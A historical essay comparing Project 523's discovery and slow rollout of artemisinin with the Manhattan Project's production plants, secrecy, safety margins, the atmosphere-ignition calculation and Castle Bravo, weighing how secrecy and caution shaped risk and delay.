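In March 1972 Tu reported the animal results at a program meeting in Nanjing, and the national office asked for a trial in Hainan that year. No drug factory would help make the extract, so the group soaked the plant in household water vats. Long exposure to the solvents in poorly ventilated rooms damaged the health of several staff members, and Tu developed toxic hepatitis. Better ventilation would have reduced this risk without delaying the search.

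Meanwhile, pharmacologists at the institute had found possible signs of tissue damage in a few test animals. They wanted to repeat the tests until they could show that the extract was harmless. The repeat tests were inconclusive because nobody could tell whether the extract had caused the damage or the animals had already been unhealthy. Malaria is seasonal, so missing that summer's cases would have meant waiting another year.

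Tu offered to take the extract herself. In July, with official approval, she and two colleagues spent a week under observation in a Beijing hospital. One or two readings fluctuated briefly, but tests of the liver, kidneys and heart were normal. Five more people took the extract in early August, and the institute then agreed to treat patients. Researchers later concluded that the suspicious tissue was mostly due to the animals' own poor health.

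Self-testing was a shortcut taken instead of finishing the animal work. Eight healthy volunteers were too few to reveal harm unless it was common and fast-acting, as were the four patients in the first German test of chloroquine. The trial also could not resolve the pharmacologists' question, because a person can feel well and have normal blood tests despite damage that would be visible under a microscope.

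Testing on themselves also protected patients. An extract that poisoned people quickly would have harmed researchers who knew the risk, in a hospital, before it reached sick villagers. The group tested itself again in 1973, when it had no dispute to get around. Pure artemisinin had caused nothing worse than drooling, vomiting and diarrhea in a few dogs, yet four researchers took it before any patient did. Tu says in her lecture that the aim in 1972 was to start trials sooner without compromising patients' safety. In an earlier article, *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* (Tu, 2011), she adds that the Cultural Revolution had left no practical way to run clinical trials of new drugs. It is harder to know how free her junior colleagues were to refuse, since they were working on a military assignment.

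### The first patients

From August to October 1972, Tu's team treated 21 patients in Hainan. Eleven had vivax malaria, nine had falciparum, and one had both. Doctors at a Beijing hospital treated nine more. Tu reports that the treatment worked in all thirty, though the program's bulletin that November listed the success rate in Hainan as "over 90%".

In November the chemist Zhong Yurong and her assistant isolated the crystals that the group later identified as the active ingredient. For the first trial of these crystals, in the fall of 1973, the institute sent artemisinin tablets to Hainan, where doctors gave them to five patients with falciparum malaria. Only one recovered as hoped, two improved somewhat, and two did not respond. Staff in Beijing then found the tablets so hard that they could barely crush them with a mortar. They rushed capsules to Hainan, and these cured three patients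 with vivax malaria before the season ended. Checking whether a tablet fell apart in water would have caught the fault before five people with a potentially fatal disease relied on the tablets.

The trial did not show whether pure artemisinin could cure falciparum malaria, and the Beijing institute again considered giving up. Other teams were able to continue the work because the program shared results internally. Researchers from Shandong had heard Tu speak in Nanjing and got similar results from local plants. The deputy head of the Yunnan office missed that meeting and did not learn of the discovery until the end of 1972. A few months later, his colleagues isolated artemisinin from a plant one of them had noticed on a university campus. Starting in late 1974, the physician Li Guoqiao gave the Yunnan product to 18 patients, 14 of them with falciparum malaria, and all of them responded.

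By November 1978, 45 organizations had treated 6,555 patients with qinghao extracts or artemisinin. Of these patients, 2,099 received artemisinin, including 141 with cerebral malaria, a form of falciparum malaria that affects the brain. The Lasker Foundation, which later gave Tu a prize, reports that 131 of the 141 recovered and that the researchers saw no harmful side effects.

Faurant, who negotiated for a French drug company that licensed one of the drugs, calls these trials the uncontrolled distribution of experimental drugs by rural health workers. That seems too harsh a description of all the trials, because the program trained field staff to count parasites and take temperatures in the same way. But most patients were treated without a comparison group, and the trials could easily have missed rare or delayed harm. Later animal studies found that artemisinin could kill rat embryos,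 and for many years doctors avoided giving it and related drugs in early pregnancy. Repeated high doses of two related drugs also damaged the brain stem in dogs, though doctors never confirmed this damage in people.

### Publishing without names

The first paper on artemisinin appeared in a Chinese journal in 1977, more than four years after Tu's group had isolated the drug. The paper, which the Ministry of Health approved, described the drug's chemical structure and listed only a collaborative research group as its author. The first account in English, in the *Chinese Medical Journal* of December 1979, also appeared under a group name.

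By then it was too late to use artemisinin for its original purpose, because the United States had left Vietnam, and China and Vietnam had become enemies. Chinese factories made several hundred thousand ampoules of artemisinin for urgent military use in 1978 and early 1979. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese troops were the first to use the drug in war, when they invaded Vietnam in 1979.

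Secrecy did not protect China's commercial interest in artemisinin. The country had no patent law until 1985, and once the structure was published, nobody could patent the molecule itself. American army scientists, who found the same plant growing near Washington, could study the drug without China's permission.

The group names also hid who had done the work. At a malaria meeting in Shanghai in 2008, the American researcher Louis Miller asked who had discovered artemisinin, and nobody could tell him. Miller and his colleague Xinzhuan Su traced the discovery to Tu through formerly confidential documents and published their account in 2011. Tu received the Lasker award that year and a Nobel Prize in 2015. Secrecy only partly explains why her role had been so little known, since she had published papers on the plant's chemistry under her own name from 1981. Historians at Peking University object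 to giving her all the credit, because the state assigned her the project and many other teams turned the discovery into a drug. Yuan and colleagues, who work at Tu's institute, give her a larger role.

### The failed partnership with WHO

China wanted to sell the drugs abroad and looked to WHO for help. In October 1981 a WHO-sponsored group of malaria experts met in Beijing and heard seven Chinese papers. The visitors were enthusiastic but found too little data on toxicity and on how the body processes the drugs. WHO representatives toured Chinese factories the following year and found none that met Good Manufacturing Practice, the American standard for keeping drugs clean and consistent from batch to batch. This was a serious problem for injections meant for very ill patients.

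The two sides agreed on seven research projects, but the cooperation soon lapsed. WHO's malaria group then suggested that China work with the US Army's Walter Reed research institute. Talks on this lasted more than two years but also failed, partly because neither government trusted the other. China had also ruled that all research data, samples and negotiations had to go through a single office of the Health Ministry.

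In *A Brief History of Qinghaosu*, White, Hien and Nosten (2015) blame WHO as well. Its tropical disease program chose to develop arteether, a relative of artemisinin that Chinese chemists had already made and rejected. It also concentrated on oil-based injections, which the body absorbs unreliably, instead of the tablets and intravenous drugs that doctors now rely on. White and his coauthors were among the researchers in Asia who grew tired of waiting and tested Chinese products themselves, so they are not neutral. But later evidence supports their view of the drugs. In trials that began in 2003, injections of artesunate, a water-soluble derivative made in China in 1977, cut deaths from severe malaria by 35 percent compared with quinine.

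### Combination therapy and the long delay

Artemisinin kills parasites quickly but leaves the body within hours, so the infection often returns after a short course. In 1982 Zhou Yiqing and a colleague at the military academy proposed pairing it with a slower drug that would kill the remaining parasites. The pairing should also slow resistance. If one parasite in a billion resists each drug, and the two traits are independent, only one in a billion billion resists both.

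The academy combined the derivative artemether with lumefantrine, another product of Project 523, and registered the tablet in China in 1992. In 1994 it sold the foreign rights, for 4 percent of annual sales abroad, to the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis. Novartis launched the tablet as Coartem in 1999. WHO recommended such combinations in 2001 for countries where older drugs were failing, and in 2006 for uncomplicated falciparum malaria in every affected country.

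| Years | From | To | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1979 | First patients | First paper in English | Secrecy and unfinished research |
| 1979–1991 | First paper in English | First large randomized trials | Factory standards, missing safety data, distrust |
| 1991–2001 | First large trials | WHO's limited recommendation | Doubts abroad, slow trials, reluctant donors |
| 2001–2006 | Limited recommendation | General recommendation | Money and supply |

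Secrecy directly explains at most seven of these 34 years, and probably fewer. Chinese scientists worked out the drug's full structure only in the winter of 1975–76, and their large trials ran until 1978. Outside laboratories might have done some of this faster if Tu's group had published in 1972.

Secrecy also caused some of the later delay. Faurant thinks working in hiding prevented the scientists from doing proper studies and left foreign companies with poor records. The French company first met its Chinese partners in 1989 and launched injectable artemether in 1993. In between, it had to rewrite the whole technical file and commission new animal toxicity studies, even though doctors had already used the drug widely in people. The state of the factories, however, was due to China's poverty and little experience of foreign drug rules, not to secrecy.

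Lack of money held back the final stage. Most people with malaria could not afford a new drug, and donors kept paying for chloroquine and other cheap medicines that no longer worked well. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that WHO bought two million artemisinin-based treatments in 2003 and thirty million in 2004, with support from the new Global Fund, which pools donors' money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The drugs had not changed much in a year, so the increase is strong evidence that lack of funding had limited their use. Even then, qinghao ran short because the money for 2004 came after the planting season.

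The later delays were probably the deadliest. In the 1970s chloroquine still cured most malaria in Africa. By the 1990s it was failing there, and White and colleagues write that continued use of ineffective drugs was killing millions of people, mostly African children. Factory standards kept Chinese firms out of the market even longer, and WHO's procurement list included none of their malaria drugs until 2007.

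During the long wait for combinations, companies sold artemisinin drugs without a partner drug, often with little regulation. WHO urged them to stop in 2006, more than twenty years after Zhou's proposal. By 2015, artemisinin-resistant falciparum parasites had spread from the coast of Vietnam to the Myanmar-India border.

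## The Manhattan Project's plants: spare capacity and compartmentalization

The Manhattan Project was far larger than Project 523. It employed around 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in a thousand Americans, and most of them built or ran factories. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the total cost at $2 billion. About 80 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which made the explosive material. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent.

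A bomb could use either of two materials. When a neutron hits an atom of either one, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. One is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two kinds are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to sort the atoms by a weight difference of about 1 percent. Enriched uranium has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

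The other material is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* explains that in a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons, uranium-238 atoms absorb some of them, and the resulting atoms decay into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can then separate it from the uranium.

### Five methods at once

| Method in 1942 | How it works | What became of it |
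|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter uranium gas molecules cross a porous barrier slightly faster | Full-scale plant at Oak Ridge |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of lighter atoms more sharply | Full-scale plant at Oak Ridge |
| Centrifuge | Heavier gas molecules move outward in a spinning cylinder | Canceled in November 1942 |
| Graphite reactor | Makes plutonium, using graphite to slow the neutrons | Three reactors at Hanford |
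| Heavy-water reactor | Makes plutonium, using a rare form of water to slow the neutrons | Backup only |

In *Conant & the Bomb*, Hershberg counts four methods because he treats the two kinds of reactor as one. On May 23, 1942, Conant met the program's leaders, who hoped to have six bombs by July 1944 but could not agree on how to make the bomb material. Conant reasoned that German physicists had started in 1939 with the same facts and might be a year ahead. He thought a three-month delay could be fatal, so he recommended backing every method. He also admitted to Bush that scientists whose method was rejected might complain to other physicists or to the public.

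The arithmetic of gaseous diffusion shows why nobody could tell which enrichment method would work best. The lighter molecules weigh 349 atomic mass units and the heavier ones 352, so the lighter ones cross a barrier √(352/349), or 1.0043, times as fast. Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising the ratio of light to heavy atoms more than 1,200-fold. That takes nearly 1,700 barriers in a row, even if each one works perfectly, and in 1942 nobody had made a barrier good enough for a factory.

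Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the program's executive committee considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, but Conant dissuaded it. In November the leaders canceled the centrifuge and moved gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the reactor directly to full scale, without pilot plants. Atomic Archive adds that they asked the chemical company DuPont to look into making more heavy water in case graphite failed.

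Backing several uranium methods helped in a way Conant had not planned, because by April 1945 the Oak Ridge plants were working in series, each feeding slightly richer uranium to the next. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Arthur Squires's Interview*, Squires, an engineer on the gaseous diffusion plant, said that without that plant the country would probably not have had two bombs until at least mid-1946. He was judging his own plant, but the electromagnetic plant did depend on the others for enriched feed.

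The first plant in the series used a sixth method, thermal diffusion, in which lighter molecules drift toward the hot wall of a pipe whose other wall is cold. Philip Abelson had been developing it for the Navy, but *More Uranium Research* notes that by 1942 he had lost all contact with the main atomic program. Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, took up the idea only in the spring of 1944. On June 18 General Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a full-scale plant, which started up on September 16. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013) credits the plant with shortening the war by about three weeks. The method might have saved more time if Abelson and the main program had stayed in touch.

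### Distance and spare channels at Hanford

The Chicago team built the first reactor under the stands of a university football stadium, with almost no safety distance around it. Conant reportedly turned white when he heard this in November 1942, but thought it was too late to stop the experiment.

The Chicago scientists and DuPont's engineers set minimum distances for the plutonium plants before anyone chose a site. They wanted a hazardous area of at least 12 by 16 miles, with no main highway, railroad or workers' village within 10 miles of it and no town of more than 1,000 people within 20. The laboratory had to be at least 8 miles from the nearest reactor or chemical plant. Hanford, on the Columbia River, met these conditions, and the government took nearly 500,000 acres and made about 1,500 people leave. The distances would have limited the deaths from a reactor explosion, but they gave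 less protection against the radioactive releases that later occurred during routine operation.

DuPont had a small reactor at Oak Ridge to learn from, but it was air-cooled and ran at 1,000 kilowatts. Each Hanford reactor was water-cooled and had to run at 250,000. The engineers had no time to build another pilot plant in between.

The Hanford design was a huge block of graphite with channels running through it for uranium fuel and cooling water. A chain reaction continues only if the neutrons from each split atom split, on average, at least one more. Water, metal tubes and control rods absorb some of those neutrons, so the reactor needs enough fuel to make up the loss. The physicists' calculations called for about 1,500 channels. DuPont built 2,004, or 34 percent more.

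Accounts differ on who was responsible for the reactor's spare capacity. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004), an engineer who worked on the reactor credits Hood Worthington, DuPont's head of design, with adding the one-third overcapacity that was normal in chemical plants. The museum's *The Control Room* credits George Graves, whose colleagues wrote a poem about his demand for "stuff to spare". In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, the DuPont chemist recalled that he and the physicist John Wheeler had pressed for the change, and that he and Graves took it to the manufacturing managers one Saturday afternoon.

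The factory was about to ship the reactor's shield blocks, and nobody could have made the extra holes once the blocks reached Hanford. The change delayed the work by about a week and made Babcock unpopular with the manufacturing staff for some time. He told the managers that the reactor needed a reserve because slightly thicker tubes, extra instrument holes and other small changes were using up neutrons, but he did not warn them of a particular danger. According to Atomic Archive, some scientists thought DuPont was being too cautious.

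Splitting uranium produces many kinds of lighter atom, and Wheeler was specifically concerned that some of them might absorb neutrons. Physicists measure how readily an atom does this in units called barns, and the highest value they knew was about 50,000. Wheeler calculated that the reactor could tolerate leftover atoms of up to about 150,000 barns. He and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of such absorption in the small reactor, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough. Babcock could have insisted on new measurements but wanted to stay on good terms with the operators, and more than forty years later he was still unsure whether he had made the right choice.

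Just after midnight on September 27, 1944, the first Hanford reactor began running at a higher power than any reactor before it. It ran well for about three hours. Then the power began to fall, and by the 28th the reactor had shut itself down.

The cause was xenon-135, which has a neutron-absorption cross-section of about 3.5 million barns. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about seven hours. The xenon therefore built up only after the reactor had been running for a while, and it absorbed enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. With the reactor off, the xenon decayed with a half-life of nine hours, and the reaction could start again. Wheeler recognized this kind of delay and picked three pairs of elements that might explain it. Three teams calculated how each pair would behave, and the curve for iodine and xenon matched the reactor's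 record. A group near Chicago soon saw the same effect by running a research reactor at full power for twelve hours. A longer run there that summer, before Hanford started up, could have revealed the problem.

Operators overcame the xenon by loading fuel into the spare channels. According to Bankoff, the power held steady with around 1,950 channels loaded, so the reactor needed about 450 of the 504 spares. A 25 percent margin would have provided only 1,875 channels, which would have been too few. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day.

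Bankoff thinks that without the spares the reactor might never have worked. Babcock thought it could still have run at lower power, which produces less xenon, and made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so at that rate one reactor would have needed 60 days instead of 24 to make enough for a bomb. Even by Babcock's estimate, a week's delay before construction saved each reactor more than a month per bomb.

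DuPont also prepared for a reactor that ran too fast. Babcock remembered that 29 boron-steel safety rods hung above the reactor and could drop about thirty feet in two or three seconds. Operators dropped them at almost every shutdown to make sure they worked.

### The criticality warning at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge's staff could not leave a safety margin against a danger they did not know about. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman writes that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos said he had to go there and see the work. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way.

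The danger was a criticality accident, an unintended chain reaction that gives off a burst of radiation. Army officials knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in one place, but they did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. Later measurements put the minimum for a chain reaction at about 0.8 kilograms in water, compared with about 23 kilograms for a solid ball of metal surrounded by water. That ratio is closer to a thirtieth than to the hundredth Feynman remembered. The radiation could have killed people standing nearby, but a solution would not have exploded like a bomb, although Feynman says the plant would have blown up.

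Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium was safe in solutions and in boxes of dry powder, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. There he found boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall, which Segrè had missed. The simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes farther apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give rules to the staff without explaining them. Oppenheimer had foreseen resistance and told Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman added the condition that the staff must fully understand how a chain reaction worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

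Once the engineers understood the danger, they set up groups to do their own calculations. They designed a new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman came back to check the blueprints, he pointed to a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that they had overlooked it. People with only a list of rules would not have known what to look for to find the fault.

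Feynman was a practiced storyteller, and much of this account rests on his word. *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of his wartime electronics, does say that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor. The study blames the danger on "inexpert technicians", but the technicians' quick response suggests that they lacked information more than skill. Los Alamos had worked out its limits mostly by calculation. A research group at Oak Ridge took up the problem in late 1945, after the war, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

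### The explosion in Philadelphia

In late August 1944, officers at Oak Ridge asked ten soldiers to volunteer for work at the thermal diffusion pilot plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard. They told the men that the process was untried, the job was very dangerous and the work would help win the war. Anyone could leave the room, but nobody did. The soldiers did not know what the danger was, whereas Fairley had explained the risks of malaria to his volunteers at Cairns.

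On September 2, two engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, and one of the soldiers, Arnold Kramish, were clearing a blocked tube when a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in the process, exploded and broke nearby steam pipes. The gas reacted with the steam to form hydrofluoric acid, which burns skin and lungs. Bragg and Meigs died. The acid blinded Kramish for a week, and two soldiers outside the room were critically injured. One of them, John Hoffman, dragged the victims out. The cloud drifted over much of the yard and reached a battleship 200 yards away, according to the museum's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*. The full-scale plant at Oak Ridge started up two weeks later.

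Groves kept the accident secret. Hoffman received a medal but could not tell anyone about it until 1946. A Catholic chaplain who tended the injured got a thick coating of the uranium compound on his hands. In *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 3* (2014), Kramish recalls telephoning him in 1980. The chaplain was in the hospital with skin and prostate cancer and still wanted to know what the yellow gas had been. Nobody can say whether the uranium contributed to his illness, but he had a medical reason to know what he had been exposed to.

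In 1944 an enemy could have learned a great deal from the word "uranium", which was a reason for secrecy. That reason disappeared in August 1945, when the government publicly described thermal diffusion. The Navy honored Bragg only in 1993, after a campaign by Kramish and Bragg's brother. The Y-12 National Security Complex reported in 2013 that Meigs had still received nothing.

### What Congress and Soviet intelligence knew

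Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked where the money was going. Later they briefed a few leaders who could approve the spending and keep their colleagues quiet. Wellerstein argues that this secrecy hid the rising cost. Bush had estimated $400 million, a fifth of the final figure.

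Most workers knew as little about the project as Congress did. William Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, had to call uranium by its code name, Tuballoy, or face prison, according to the museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

Soviet intelligence obtained details of the bomb's design despite the project's compartmentalization. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on information from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, described the design of the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in February 1945. Harry Truman, who had tried to investigate the project as a senator, did not receive his first full briefing until April 25, thirteen days after becoming president. *The atomic bomb* (2026) reports that Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet program after the Potsdam Conference that summer.

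This record does not by itself refute Groves's case for compartmentalization, which was that it limited how much a spy or careless talker could give away and kept scientists focused on their own work. The worst known leaks came from Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss one another's problems. Stricter rules there might have limited what Fuchs could steal, but open discussion also helped the laboratory solve the hard problem of detonating a plutonium bomb.

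Groves could also point out that Germany and Japan learned nothing useful. Wellerstein credits this more to their weak spying in the United States, which missed several prominent leaks. Physical security was not always good either. After the war, Feynman was able to open nine filing cabinets holding copies of Los Alamos's secret documents because they all had the same combination, taken from the first digits of the constant *e*.

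Groves's claim about efficiency is the weakest part of his case. Feynman took over a computing team of young soldiers who had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, and they solved nine in the next three months, which was nine times as fast. Part of the gain came from other changes. The team's previous leader had stopped supervising it, and under Feynman the soldiers learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Secrecy also made the program harder to check from within. Hershberg writes that Conant was the only scientist who could see how all the parts were progressing.

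Under compartmentalization, the staff at Oak Ridge could have been warned about slow neutrons, since they needed to know about them to do their jobs safely. The system failed there because the officers who decided what the staff needed to know did not understand the danger themselves. But safety work requires wide access, which is also useful to a spy. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation safety officer, and the job took him through many of its buildings.

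### Going on without a German rival

Fear of a German bomb had justified the haste, but in June 1942, within weeks of Conant's advice to back every method, German leaders decided not to attempt an industrial program. The Allies had no firm evidence of this until November 1944, when an American scientific intelligence team in Strasbourg found German physicists' papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos soon afterward because he thought the reason for the work no longer existed.

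Almost everyone else stayed. People were still dying in the war with Japan, and by then the plants were close to producing enough material. The project's aim had shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan, which Wellerstein calls "mission creep". The shift had already begun by May 1943, when the committee overseeing the project discussed a Japanese naval base as the first target. In the name of secrecy, fewer than a dozen people dealt with such questions, and hardly anyone else could ask whether the change was right.

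Scientists in Chicago, who had finished much of their work, tried to reopen the question. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck argued that the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race if it used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised that month that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Fermi later told Babcock that there were no bombs to spare for a demonstration.

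Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to take up atomic research in 1939, then wrote a petition to Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Seventy Chicago scientists signed the final version, dated July 17. Szilard sent it through official channels to keep the bomb secret, but Groves's office held it until August 1, and Truman never saw it.

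The petition might not have changed Truman's mind, and Chicago's scientists did not all agree with it. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 15 percent favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. But because the scientists could not speak publicly, officials could delay their arguments by holding on to a document.

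### The Smyth Report

Groves had begun planning what to make public more than a year before the bombings. In the spring of 1944 the project commissioned Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write its technical history. The government released the history, known as the Smyth Report, on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It explained the physics of the chain reaction and described how the project had made its materials, but left out the design of the bomb and the details of plutonium chemistry.

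Groves's staff wrote rules for what the Smyth Report could include. A fact that was important to understanding the project could go in if competent scientists already knew it or could easily guess it, or if a team of fifteen, with no more than five senior members, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year. The rules reflected the fact that some information would not stay secret for long. Scientists could tell from the published report which subjects they could now discuss freely and that they could not discuss the rest.

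The report gave voters and members of Congress their first real account of the project, but it came too late to inform any wartime decision. Other governments also learned from it which production methods had worked, and the Soviet Union printed a translation within months. The first version contained a sentence about an unforeseen poisoning effect that had nearly kept the Hanford reactors from operating. Princeton University Press left that sentence out of its edition, but the Soviet translation included it.

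## The first bombs: what was calculated, what was tested and who was exposed

By July 1945 the plants had produced enough material for three bombs. Los Alamos exploded one in New Mexico on July 16, and American aircraft dropped the other two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before the one in New Mexico, so the scientists had to decide which questions they could answer by calculation and which needed a test.

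### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The most extreme danger, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, had come up three years earlier. In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, California, to discuss how a bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to use the bomb's heat to start fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. He then realized that the same heat might fuse nitrogen in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, so a self-sustaining reaction could burn through the whole atmosphere.

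Oppenheimer took the risk of a runaway reaction seriously enough to travel to Michigan and consult Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the Chicago research. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Without them, such a reaction was extremely unlikely. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said in 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

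The best-known analysis is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, usually called LA-602. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so the decision to go ahead was based on earlier versions of the argument. Teller admitted in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than later ones would be, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

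The danger depends on whether hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy that can heat more air. But hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as radiation, most of which escapes. LA-602 compares the two with a "safety factor":

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

When the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The factor falls as the temperature rises, which LA-602 calls the "only disquieting feature" of the analysis. LA-602 puts the lowest value at about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 million electron volts, or roughly 116 billion degrees Celsius. Fusion would have to release 60 percent more energy than the calculation assumed before the reaction could spread.

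The real margin was much larger than 1.6, because LA-602 overstated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so LA-602 assumed a value of 2 barns, the most that the size of the nuclei seemed to allow. The highest value found in experiments with neutrons hitting nitrogen was about an eighth of a barn. If nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other no more readily than that, the energy gained would be 16 times smaller and the safety factor would be about 26. LA-602 also assumed that all the energy from fusion stayed where it was released.

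No bomb of the time could heat enough air, either. LA-602 estimated that the reaction could sustain itself only in a ball of air at least 57 meters in radius. Heating the nuclei in that ball to 10 million electron volts would take the energy from splitting more than 1,000 metric tons of uranium or plutonium, and the first bomb split less than two kilograms. Even with a far bigger bomb, radiation passing through the hot air would take extra energy from the electrons. The abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, counts this as a further safety factor.

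LA-602 still allowed for a remote possibility that air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The government kept the report classified until 1973, although Bethe (1946) had already discussed the danger in a magazine article that March, before the Navy's first tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

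### "Three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

No known calculation produced that number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to calculate one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent concludes that Compton probably did state the figure.

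The figure is therefore worthless as a measure of the danger, but it may show how much risk one of the project's leaders would accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 6,900 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. That comparison ignores everyone who would never have been born. Kent, writing about particle colliders, argues that ordinary radiation-safety policy would allow a yearly risk of global catastrophe no higher than about one in a million billion, even if it gave no value to future generations. Compton's threshold was billions of times higher. A war can justify more risk than a physics experiment, but a handful of physicists judged this risk for the whole world, and almost nobody else knew about it.

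### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, and thought it might reach 8, but the bomb yielded 15. They had treated one ingredient of the fuel as almost inert, but it took part in a reaction they had overlooked and released far more energy than they expected.

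Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, landed on inhabited islands. American forces did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, until about two days later. The dust also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. In the 1990s, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 Marshall Islanders born before the test, 60 percent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). Some of these people would have developed cancer anyway.

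The designers' upper estimate of 8 megatons allowed for errors in the reactions they had included, but the extra energy came from one they had left out. LA-602's factor of 1.6 likewise covers errors in the nitrogen reactions but not a reaction missing from the model. LA-602 is more convincing than the Bravo estimate because it checks for missing reactions. For example, it considers oxygen and the hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean, and finds both less dangerous than nitrogen.

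A margin can sometimes cover an unforeseen problem, as the Hanford reactor's spare channels did with the xenon. But a margin added to Bravo's expected yield would have worked only if it happened to be large enough.

### One bomb tested and one untested

Of the two bombs dropped on Japan, only the plutonium bomb used implosion, a new method that required great precision, and only a full test could show whether it worked. In a betting pool at Los Alamos, scientists' guesses for the test's yield ranged from zero to 45 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), and Oppenheimer bet on 0.3. The latest estimate of the actual yield is 24.8 kilotons.

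A test would also use up plutonium. When supplies still looked short, the laboratory ordered a 214-ton steel container to hold the test bomb, so that it could recover the plutonium if the bomb failed. By 1945 Hanford was producing enough plutonium that the staff decided to test without the container. On May 7 they rehearsed the test with about 100 tons of conventional explosive. They mixed in some radioactive material from Hanford to practice measuring how it spread.

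The uranium bomb used a much simpler mechanism, which the staff could test repeatedly without a nuclear explosion. It also needed nearly all the enriched uranium that Oak Ridge had made, so a full nuclear test would have delayed its use by months, and the scientists would have learned little they did not already expect. Testing only the uncertain plutonium design was a sensible use of scarce material, and both bombs worked.

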